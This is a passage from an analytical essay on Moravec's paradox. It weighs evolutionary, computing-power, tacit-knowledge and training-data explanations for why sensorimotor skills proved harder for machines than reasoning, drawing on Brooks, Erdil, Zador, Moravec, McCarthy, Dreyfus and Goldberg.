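Making tea involves several of these. Herbert's methods might be enough for pouring and stirring, but somebody first has to consider how many guests there are, put out enough cups and biscuits, and stack the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlor.

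Brooks answered people who listed things his robots could not do by writing that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He wanted the same freedom to work in small steps that symbolic researchers had. This is a fair defense of a robot built in 1990, but it does not answer Kirsh, who doubted that further steps of the same kind would ever lead to planning or language. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes Brooks describing how he added layers to a robot as "a very approximate hand waving model of evolution". Brooks agreed that only evidence could settle whether his approach was right, and more than three decades later, nobody has reached human language by adding layers to an insect-like robot.

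### Age and selection pressure

The premise that natural selection has optimized older skills more also needs qualifying. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, observes that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information with each other at far higher rates than people can. Age is therefore not enough to make a skill hard to reproduce. Erdil adds the condition that being better at the skill must have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. An animal that sees slightly better than others of its species benefits immediately, but one that communicates slightly better gains little if the others communicate badly. Erdil therefore thinks there was little selection pressure on communication until human culture began to develop quickly.

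Selection pressure is a sensible addition, but communication is a poor example. Many animals depend on signals to find mates, and selection on those signals can be strong. Computers have higher bandwidth mainly because they can use cables, and selection could not have produced optical fiber in animals. Bandwidth also measures only how fast a message arrives, and machines could transmit a speaker's words decades before they could work out what the speaker meant.

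Erdil mentions that the argument also requires a better design to have been possible. If evolution had reached a nearly perfect eye early on, the next few hundred million years would have added almost nothing to it. He treats AI's weak performance at some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that long optimization did produce much better systems. This is close to circular as support for Moravec's argument, which is meant to explain that weak performance.

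### What a genome can hold

Moravec described a billion years of experience encoded in the brain, but the genome limits how much of that experience can be inherited. Natural selection passes on its improvements through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain.

Erdil assumes that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and allows one byte for the strength of each, for a total of 100 terabytes. He puts the human genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs, at 400 megabytes. The correct figure is 750 megabytes, since each base pair has four possibilities and therefore holds two bits. Using the corrected figure, the brain holds about 130,000 times as much information as the genome.

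Zador makes a similar comparison, but counts the information needed to specify where each connection goes. To pick out one nerve cell among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, because 2<sup>37</sup> is slightly more than 10<sup>11</sup>. For 10<sup>14</sup> connections, the total is

10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

The human genome can hold about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, which is about 600,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections. By Zador's method, specifying its wiring would take about 7 kilobytes, which easily fits in its genome. The wiring is largely the same from one worm to another.

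Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, evolution could not have set each connection in a human brain individually, but it could have optimized the brain's wiring rules, the layout of its main parts, the way it learns, and some instincts. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a 2024 follow-up to Zador's paper, describes the result as two nested loops. In the inner loop an animal learns during its life, and in the outer loop evolution changes the genome that prepares the next generation to learn. The genome's small size may help, because it favors simple circuits that a brain can reuse in many places.

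Erdil concludes that the brain acquires its detailed connections by learning during a lifetime, while Zador emphasizes how much animals can do with hardly any time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. The two positions are compatible because wiring rules can produce a burrowing instinct without specifying every connection. But humans depend on learning more than most animals do, and a baby takes about a year to walk.

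Because of the bottleneck, an engineer who wants a machine to see needs a good initial design and a way to supply experience. The engineer does not have to copy a billion years of accumulated knowledge, because the genome has no room for it. Such a design may be short but still very hard to find, and Zador notes that evolution searched over countless quadrillions of individuals. However, researchers can sometimes copy a design that evolution found. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern of connections across a whole image, drew partly on the structure of animals' visual systems. In that case, long optimization made the skill easier to reproduce because it left a working example.

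### Designs that evolution could not reach

McCarthy objected more generally to drawing conclusions about machines from animals. Moravec had argued for neural networks on the grounds that animals have them. McCarthy called this fallacious, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Evolution has to work through animals that each survive and reproduce, while an engineer can start over and use materials that no body can grow. Even if long optimization produced an excellent solution, that doesn't show that every other solution is hard to find. McCarthy's logic was sound, although neural networks later turned out to be a very good choice for vision.

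Zador thinks engineers have much less freedom when they want a machine to do everything people do. An airplane flies faster and farther than a bird, but it cannot swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. In his view, what people call general intelligence is a specialized set of human abilities, and only a machine structured like a brain could match all of them.

The disagreement depends partly on how one describes the task. If the task is to get plates clean, engineers solved it long ago with the dishwasher, which works without looking at the plates or holding a sponge. If the task is to take plates of any shape from a crowded table and put them in the rack, a machine needs something much closer to human sight and hands. Zador listed loading a dishwasher among the things no machine could do in 2019.

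### Why old skills seem easy

Moravec's other premise is that old skills feel easy because they run unconsciously. In a comment published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that Newell, Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made a "giant mistake" in thinking they could achieve full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. *Ripples and Puddles* compares human calculation to little ripples on a deep and turbulent pool, which are possible only when the water is calm, and a computer to a shallow pan. On this account, calculation takes people so much effort mostly because they have to calm the rest of the mind.

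Erdil offers a different explanation, based on how much people differ. Strong selection tends to remove differences. If animals that see badly die young, most of the survivors see well. Erdil notes that nobody expects one person's metabolism to be ten times more efficient than another's for genetic reasons, but that research productivity in mathematics could easily differ that much. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of the typical person, so they consider mathematics hard. Arithmetic also fits this explanation, since Moravec estimated in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that exceptionally fast human calculators work at perhaps 100 times the average rate.

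For example, suppose that five adults have had equal practice at chess and walking. Their results, with invented numbers, are as follows.

| Adult | Chess rating | Crossings of a cluttered room without stumbling, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1,000 | 98 |
| Ben | 1,200 | 99 |
| Carla | 1,400 | 99 |
| Dev | 1,700 | 99 |
| Eva | 2,100 | 100 |

In the usual rating system, a chess player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of the available points. Eva is rated 700 points above Carla, who has the middle rating, so she can expect about 98 percent of the points against her. At walking, Eva is ahead by only one crossing in 100. By Erdil's measure, chess is hard and walking is easy, as most people would say.

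Suppose that a machine has a chess rating of 1,500 and makes 90 out of 100 crossings without stumbling. It is better than three of the five adults at chess, but worse than all of them at walking. To overtake Carla at walking, it would have to stumble on fewer than one in 100 crossings. How much people differ at a task therefore affects how successful the machine looks, as well as how hard the task seems.

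Erdil infers that AI will tend to automate a task earlier if the best people far outperform the typical person after equal training, though he treats this as one signal among many. The signal is unreliable for skills that build on evolutionarily old ones. People with the same training differ greatly at playing the violin, which would suggest early automation, but playing depends on fine control of the hands, a kind of skill Erdil expects to be hard to automate. Small differences between people also don't prove that evolution selected strongly for a skill. Nearly every adult can add 2 and 3, though evolution did not select for that ability.

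Differences between people also cannot explain every judgment of difficulty. Nobody can factor a typical 30-digit number in their head, so the best people are no better at it than the rest, yet everyone would call it hard. Someone alone on an island would still find long multiplication tiring. Erdil's account works best as an explanation of why people rank chess above walking, but Moravec's point about concentration better explains why thinking takes effort.

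### Whether reasoning is a separate skill

The evolutionary argument treats abstract thought as a skill that researchers can build without the older sensorimotor skills. Moravec himself wrote that reasoning is effective only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. Narayanan speculates that this dependence goes further than Moravec allowed, and that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the rest.

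One of the reasoning systems Moravec praised was STRIPS, a planning program from around 1970 for a mobile robot called Shakey. The program had a list of actions, with the conditions each one required and the changes it would make. In Shakey's most impressive performance, the plan was to find a wedge, push it against a platform to make a ramp, drive up and push a block off. As Moravec describes it, the robot carried out the plan only in pieces, in a room with clean walls and a few large, smooth objects, and took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene.

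STRIPS could plan well because its creators had already reduced the room to a few objects and actions. In an ordinary kitchen, deciding which of a thousand things matter is a large part of the reasoning. Narayanan likewise argues that symbolic programs in general work on closed problems but go wrong quickly on open-ended ones, where reasoning requires common sense. People who cite Moravec's paradox usually list common sense among the things machines find hard. If open-ended reasoning needs it, then reasoning was easy to automate only for closed problems.

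Zador's account of the brain partly supports Narayanan. Zador writes that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle not found in a mouse's brain, and that much of human intelligence seems to come from an enlarged version of a structure early mammals already had. If people reason with that structure, abstract thought benefits from hundreds of millions of years of optimization, and the contrast between old, optimized skills and a new, unoptimized one is much weaker.

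Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI could not yet replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. He suggested that the cause might be a lack of ways to check answers, since a program can find out at once whether it has won at chess but not whether a legal argument is good. The rapid progress of AI in mathematics since then fits this suggestion, because a computer can check a formal proof. AI systems have also taken on a growing share of research work that is harder to check, which fits less well with his doubts.

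### What language models imply for Brooks's order

Language models are the best available test of Brooks's order of development. They acquired fluent language and a good deal of reasoning mainly by learning to predict text, without having bodies.

Brooks's claim that language and other abilities are simple compared with sensing and acting has held up well. Erdil finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots, since language is a new skill in evolutionary terms. Brooks also claimed that these abilities depend on sensing and acting, which has held up poorly. In 1990 he dismissed typed input and output as no longer of interest because they are not physically grounded, meaning that no sensors or motors connect them to the world. Zador proposed in 2019 that AI should aim first for the intelligence of a mouse, after which human intelligence might be only a small step away.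 But neural networks learned to write essays without going through a mouse-like stage.

In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, written about a year after the release of ChatGPT, Brooks recalled that he and others had argued for decades that human language is strongly grounded in things other than language. They had concluded that a program like ChatGPT could not consistently perform at a level that seemed human. He wrote that these arguments were now "challenged or broken" and that he did not yet know how to fix them. He still denied that ChatGPT understands language as people do, but admitted that this conflicted with an argument in his own 2002 book, which implied that a complete system of this kind, running at a normal speed, does understand.

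In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks considered another reading of his timeline, that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged. If so, AI researchers could skip the earlier stages and start with symbols. He rejected this because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was reasonable evidence about robots, but it did not show that a machine without a body would fail at language. The success of language models favors the reading he rejected, although they learn from examples rather than following the handwritten rules symbolic researchers had in mind.

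A defender of Brooks can reply that the models got their grounding from people, because the text they were trained on records what humans learned by using their eyes and hands. This is the cultural transmission that Kirsh described, with a machine as the recipient. If the reply is right, language and reasoning may have needed bodies to develop, but a machine can learn them from the written record. Brooks's claim could then still stand as an account of how human intelligence arose, but not as advice to researchers about what to build first.

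The remaining dispute is about what the models still lack. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues that a system can predict language without grounding, but must act and observe the results to understand causes. A digital environment could be enough for this. The paper's example is an agent that earns money online by selling code fixes and data processing, and learns from what sells. *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, had already proposed operating systems and databases as environments for research on intelligent agents.

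Other researchers think that a body, or something like one, is still necessary. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) argues that language models, though fluent, lack something profound. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) reports that a team of neuroscientists wants the next generation of AI to have a sense of embodiment, so that it reasons better and is safer. Embodiment may improve the models, but to restore Brooks's order, these researchers would have to show that reasoning is impossible without it. That becomes harder to argue as models without bodies get better at reasoning.

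## Computing power, fixed rules and training data as explanations

In the 1970s Moravec thought machines could not see because computers were too slow, a simpler explanation than evolution. He spent much of the decade programming the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera, to cross a room without hitting anything. Before each move, the program took nine pictures from slightly different positions, used them to work out how far away the obstacles were, and planned a path. *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1981) reports that the Cart moved one meter every ten to fifteen minutes and took about five hours to cover 20 meters.

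The test runs give this explanation some support. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes an outdoor run in which the shadows moved by up to half a meter between one move and the next. The program tracked the Cart's position using points of high contrast, and it lost track because it often chose the edges of shadows. A much faster computer would have avoided this problem.

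Other failures had little to do with speed. The program never missed a chair, but it missed Moravec's simple white cardboard shapes about half the time because they had so little detail to follow. He also found a mistake in the program, which predicted where each move would take the Cart but ignored the prediction when deciding which points to trust. After he corrected this and ran the program on the saved outdoor pictures, almost all the position errors disappeared, although the computer was no faster.

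### The 1976 calculation

In 1978, Moravec estimated that computers fell short by a factor of 100,000. This estimate condensed a calculation in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), which compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated each image as a million points.
2. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges. Each image therefore goes through about 1,000 operations.
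3. The eye processes about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 million-point operations a second.
4. The PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, or about a sixteenth of a million. A million points would take 160 seconds.
5. The gap is therefore 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a program does not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture, but he had no measurement to support the reduction.

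He also compared the whole brain with the PDP-10 by counting how many different states each could reach in a second. If 40 billion nerve cells act as switches that can change once every thousandth of a second, the brain has a capacity of 40 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second. The PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions a second, each a choice among 2<sup>27</sup> possibilities, which gives it a capacity of at most 27 × 10<sup>6</sup> bits a second. The ratio is about 1.5 million, which Moravec rounded to a million. This argument is weaker than the one about vision because it relies on a measure of how unpredictable a machine's next state is, and a random noise generator would score well on that measure without computing anything useful.

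Moravec expected the gap to close quickly. He predicted that the cost of computing would fall by a factor of 100 in five years and another factor of 10 in the next five. A million dollars bought about a thousand small computers in 1976, so by 1986 it would buy the equivalent of a million, which he estimated was enough to match a human brain. He compared AI to early flight, in which designers learned most about wings after they had engines strong enough to get a poor airplane off the ground.

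### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, answered within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even on computers a billion times faster. But he thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". The "perhaps" shows that McCarthy too considered vision harder. He conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power that Moravec wanted.

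Moravec and McCarthy disagreed mainly about methods. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only needed faster machines. McCarthy called this "simply false" and replied using Moravec's own figures. At 160 seconds each, a thousand operations would take about 44 hours for one picture, or about nine hours on a newer model of the PDP-10. Anyone who knew a brute-force method of seeing could therefore demonstrate it on a single picture. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

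This is a strong objection, because no such demonstration existed. Moravec's essay does suggest a partial answer, that researchers find good methods by trying many bad ones. Someone who waits two days to see the effect of each change will not make many changes. For example, the Cart's computer was free enough for full runs only on some nights between 2 and 6 a.m. and on some weekend mornings. Moravec completed only three full runs in the last week before his laboratory moved. Slow computers therefore delayed the discovery of methods as well as their use.

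Moravec thought his colleagues avoided the subject of computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he wrote that they feared AI would look impractical and lose funding if they admitted how inadequate their machines might be.

### Later estimates and a modern chip

Moravec revised his figures several times. By the 1990s he was measuring computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

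100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina and concluded that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. (He gave the retina an area of less than one square centimeter. It is actually about eleven, so his method should have given a few million MIPS.)

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. This is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and could have found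 a tenth or a hundredth just as plausible. Within about a dozen years, better chess programs were playing at grandmaster level on phones while examining far fewer positions. The amount of computing a task requires depends on the program, as McCarthy had argued.

Moravec had better evidence from what robots could do at each computing speed. Programs running at 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. He thought 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find objects in clutter, because programs at 10 MIPS could already do this in about an hour.

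He also observed that AI researchers worked with roughly 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. Chess was an exception because it brought so much publicity that computer companies lent their fastest machines to it. Faster computers may therefore explain part of chess's early lead over vision, although they could not have helped so much without a known method that used them well.

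In a review of his own forecasts, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) showed how both the estimate and the date had moved.

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second to match the brain | When he expected them |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo program |
| Mid-1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> | 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
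| 1990s | 10<sup>14</sup> | About 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

The last increase, which was tenfold, came from comparing the retina with the brain by volume instead of by number of nerve cells, which shows how uncertain the estimates were. Moravec also recalled McCarthy's view that human-level AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly said would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

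Hardware has now passed even the highest of these estimates. Nvidia's B200, a chip that AI companies use in large numbers, performs roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about twenty times Moravec's last figure for the brain. The comparison is rough, because MIPS count general instructions and the chip reaches this speed only on the large, regular calculations that neural networks use. A B200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, which a robotics company can easily afford, but connecting a robot to one does not give the robot a person's manual skill.

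### Why dexterity did not arrive with the hardware

Companies have not used most of the computing available to them for robots. In data up to mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the largest robot models for handling objects were typically trained with about 1 percent as much computing as leading models in other fields. It concluded that computing power does not seem to be what limits these models. Some came from Google and Nvidia, which could have used far more computing, so a shortage of something else probably limited them.

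In 2022, Google connected one of the largest language models of its day to a robot in a system called SayCan. The language model chose which of the robot's existing skills to use next. According to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a robotics researcher, the skills worked only in certain contexts and the system "hardly generalized". The language model had required an enormous amount of computing, but nearly all of it went into learning about text, which did little to help the robot grip objects.

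Computing power still matters in a narrower way. A language model can run in a data center and take several seconds to reply, while a robot may have to react before a cup falls. According to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, this reverses the usual order of design, with engineers first working out what the robot's hardware can run and then building a model that fits. A robot may therefore have to use a much smaller model than the best one available.

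The hands themselves were also an obstacle. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, notes that a well-known robot hand costs more than $100,000, although a hand with 22 independently driven joints now sells for about $6,500. Touch sensors also help, because they provide information that more computing power could not supply. In one project that Pei describes, the robot succeeded in 89 percent of attempts at eight tasks with sensors in its fingertips, and in 70 percent without them.

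### Knowledge that nobody can state

A robot with a fast computer and a good hand still needs instructions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a friend's face in a crowd and ride bicycles without being able to state the rules they follow. This tacit knowledge was a serious problem for symbolic programs, because a programmer had to write the rules down.

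In 2014 the economist David Autor used Polanyi's observation to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Computers replaced people in routine work that follows explicit procedures, such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work. They did much worse at manual jobs like cleaning, where every room is different, and at professional work that requires judgment, creativity or persuasion. Autor's division doesn't match the usual version of Moravec's paradox, because it counts a good deal of intellectual work as hard for computers.

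The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had drawn a similar division half a century earlier. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he sorted intelligent activities into four areas by how far people can reduce them to explicit rules.

| Area | Games | Recognizing patterns | Kind of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Simple association | Naming a country that begins with the last letter of the previous one | A fixed response to a rigid pattern | Decision tree or list search |
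| II. Non-formal | Riddles | Varied and distorted patterns | None |
| III. Simple formal | Nim, checkers | A typed page | Exact procedure or limited search |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go | Complex patterns in noise | Search guided by rules of thumb |

Dreyfus thought computers could handle simple association and simple formal problems, but would make only limited progress on complex formal problems and none in the non-formal area, which includes most of everyday life. In his view, researchers mistook success at logic for progress towards understanding language because they assumed that all intelligent activities lie on one continuous scale.

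His example of an open-ended problem was betting on horses. A program could consider each horse's age, jockey and past performance. But an allergy to goldenrod, or a quarrel between the jockey and the horse's owner, might decide the result. Nobody can list every such fact in advance, whereas chess is a closed problem and has no facts of this kind.

A programmer can specify chess in a few pages of rules. For example, a bishop moves diagonally over any number of empty squares, and a player wins by attacking the king so that it cannot escape. These rules are enough for a program to determine which moves are legal and when the game is over. Grandmasters cannot fully explain how they choose their moves, but the program does not need their tacit knowledge because it can find good moves by searching.

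Now suppose that the programmer has to define a cup. "An open cylinder with a handle" excludes paper cups and most Chinese teacups, and includes some saucepans. A better definition would not solve the problem, because the computer receives a grid of brightness values and first has to find the cylinder in it. The programmer might define an object's edge as anywhere neighboring values differ by more than 50, on a scale from 0 to 255. A white cup with a brightness of 190 on a pale table with a brightness of 180 then has no edge, but its shadow, at 90, does. If the programmer lowers the threshold to 5, the program detects the cup's edge, but also the wood grain and every reflection on the table. Each new rule needs exceptions, and the exceptions change with the lighting.

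Dreyfus was right that nobody could write such rules, and he understood this earlier than most AI researchers. But he was wrong to conclude that no digital computer could recognize varied patterns, because a digital computer can follow rules that no person wrote. He came close to this possibility when he quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that recognition might need a machine whose parts "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This describes a neural network fairly well, though Shannon was thinking of a new type of computer, and neural networks run on ordinary ones. Dreyfus also underestimated how well computers could play chess using search.

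### Learning the rules from examples

A neural network contains many adjustable values, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. To train a network to recognize cups, engineers show it a picture that a person has labeled, compare its answer with the label, and change every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with many pictures. Nobody has to define a cup, because the people labeling the pictures only need to recognize one.

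In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. The result convinced most computer vision researchers to switch to neural networks within a few years.

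The basic methods dated from the 1980s, but the set of labeled photographs and the graphics chips fast enough for training on it were new. Moravec had written in 1998 that carefully handwritten vision programs gave the best results at 1 MIPS, but that at 100 MIPS programs had so many values to set that learning did it better than programmers could. Learning from examples therefore removed the need to state rules, but it required enough computing power and enough examples.

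The 2012 network also helps settle the argument between Moravec and McCarthy. It needs about 1.4 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. The Cart's computer ran at about 1.5 MIPS, so if each operation took one instruction, it would have needed about 15 minutes, roughly as long as the Cart spent on each move. The real time would have been longer because the weights would not have fit in its memory. To that extent, McCarthy was right that a 1970s computer with the right program could have recognized everyday objects. However, training the network took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which would have taken the same computer about 10,000 years. Since nobody knew how to write the program by hand, Moravec was right that researchers needed far more computing power to produce it.

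### The robot data gap

Language models can learn from text that people had already written for other purposes. The model predicts each word and learns by comparing its prediction with the actual word, so nobody has to supply the answers separately. In formal mathematics, feedback can come from a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof. A model can therefore attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass.

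Someone teaching a robot to lift cups has neither advantage. People have lifted billions of cups, but they did not record how hard each finger pressed. The robot can practice, but a thousand attempts at 30 seconds each take more than eight hours. Something also has to judge each result and put the cup back, and some cups will break.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large model of text and images. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or some 11 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 86,000 years.

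Robots need video combined with the motion commands that produced it, and the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings. People had collected it by teleoperation, repeatedly steering a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, it would take 100,000 years to get a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

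The rate of data collection can increase, though. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* suggests using larger fleets of robots, along with simulation. If 10,000 robots worked around the clock, they would record 100,000 years of data in ten years. Collecting data has also become cheaper. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* mostly credits two designs, a low-cost set of robot arms called ALOHA and a handheld gripper called UMI that people can use to record a task without a robot. A complete mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to cost.

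Datasets have grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. *PrimeSim* (2026) pooled 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations, some of them simulated. Pei cites press reports that the company Generalist has collected more than 500,000 hours of data from people wearing pincer-like devices that imitate a robot's gripper. *HumanNet* (2026) assembled a million hours of video of human activity, but still describes robot learning as limited by data.

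| Collection | Length in years |
|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's first robot dataset (10,000 hours) | 1.1 |
| Demonstrations pooled for *PrimeSim* | 3.4 |
| Ambi Robotics' package-sorting records | 22 |
| Generalist's recordings from wearable devices | 57 |
| Video in *HumanNet* | 114 |
| Videos on YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | 35,000 |
| Text and images for a large model, by Goldberg's estimate | 100,000 |

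These lengths do not measure how useful the data are, because a general-purpose robot needs data from varied tasks, objects and surroundings. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, gathered its 22 years of records by sorting more than 100 million packages, but a robot would learn little from them about folding towels.

Simulation can supply unlimited practice, but it works much better for some skills than others. Goldberg notes that simulated training succeeds for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Handling depends on tiny changes in contact, friction and the shape of soft materials, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) likewise finds the difference between simulated and real behavior particularly severe in tasks that involve a lot of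 contact. Pei regards simulation as a way to multiply real recordings of contact, not to replace them.

Video shows real hands and objects, but not the forces or the exact movements in three dimensions. Goldberg did not expect computer vision to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. Some later results are more encouraging. In a project called EgoScale, which Pei describes, a robot's average task completion rose from 30 to 71 percent when its developers increased the first-person video used in early training from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. They still needed about 50 hours of closely matched human recordings and 4 hours of robot data to connect the video to the robot.

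The type of recording matters at least as much as the quantity. Pei reports a company's finding that 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves taught its robot more than 2 million hours of web video did. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot learned to serve bread from video of people doing it. It succeeded 95 percent of the time after half an hour of video, compared with 65 percent for the same program after half an hour of teleoperation, because the people moved more smoothly and in more varied ways. This was only one task, and Pei also describes a project in which success was close to zero without any robot data. But if an hour of one kind of recording can be as useful as hundreds of hours of another, Goldberg's gap in years is a poor guide to how long it will take to close.

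Goldberg's comparison shows that robot data are scarce relative to text, but his estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, which nobody has shown. An infant acquires the skills that Moravec described in about a year, though with a brain that evolved for the task. Robot developers can start with a model already trained on text and images, so they do not have to teach it from scratch what a cup looks like.

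Roboticists disagree about how much they can achieve with data alone. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports on a debate at a conference in May 2025. Daniela Rus argued for data on much the same grounds as Polanyi. She said that nobody can derive the folding of laundry from the laws of physics, so robots have to learn it from experience. Russ Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples and began to recover from its own mistakes as the set of demonstrations grew. Programmers had previously had to write such recoveries by hand. On the other side, Aude Billard argued that real-world data are too scarce and physical tasks too varied for the approach that worked with language. Leslie Kaelbling warned that robots without mathematical models of their own behavior may work for a while and then suddenly fail.

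Goldberg proposes combining the two approaches. He expects learning to work better in the end, but wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work, where they can collect training data. Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorting machines already do this. The method suits jobs that a partly capable robot can do safely. It is less useful for housework, because people will stop using a robot that drops one plate in fifty before it has collected enough data to improve.

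### What each explanation predicts

If computing power is the main obstacle, machines should master the tasks that need the least computing first and the more demanding ones as chips become cheaper. In 1998 Moravec compared this to water rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within fifty years. If this explanation is right, a faster computer should also make a robot noticeably more skillful, even with the same hands and training data.

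If fixed rules explain the paradox, a task's difficulty should depend on whether it is a closed problem, not on whether it is cognitive or physical. Welding a car body is physical, but in a factory each body arrives in the same position, so engineers can specify every movement in advance. Robots were welding cars long before they could pick up an unfamiliar cup. Persuading a customer is cognitive, but nobody can write down rules for it, so it should have stayed difficult while programs depended on handwritten rules. Once programs could learn from examples, open-ended tasks of both kinds should have become easier.

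If the main obstacle is data and feedback, progress should be fastest where people have recorded a lot of data and where machines can easily check results. Cognitive tasks with few records and slow results, such as deciding which scientific project to fund, should remain difficult long after machines can prove hard theorems. This explanation also predicts that robots will become good at walking before they become good at handling objects, because simulators are good enough to teach walking. The evolutionary account, taken literally, predicts the reverse, since animals had been walking for hundreds of millions of years before any had hands that could use a tool.

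## Testing whether human and machine difficulty run in opposite directions

To test the inversion claim, researchers would have to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then check whether the two measures run in opposite directions. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nobody has done this. Narayanan argues there that the familiar examples show a selection effect, a false pattern created by how people chose them. He divides tasks into four groups.

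| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

AI researchers have good reasons to work on tasks like soccer and web search. Soccer is a good test of progress because human players prove that it is possible, and a search engine is worth a large investment because it does something people can't do for themselves. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, get much less attention. Programmers solve thousands of tasks like tic-tac-toe without drawing attention to them, and so many attempts to solve problems like predicting stock prices have failed that few serious researchers try.

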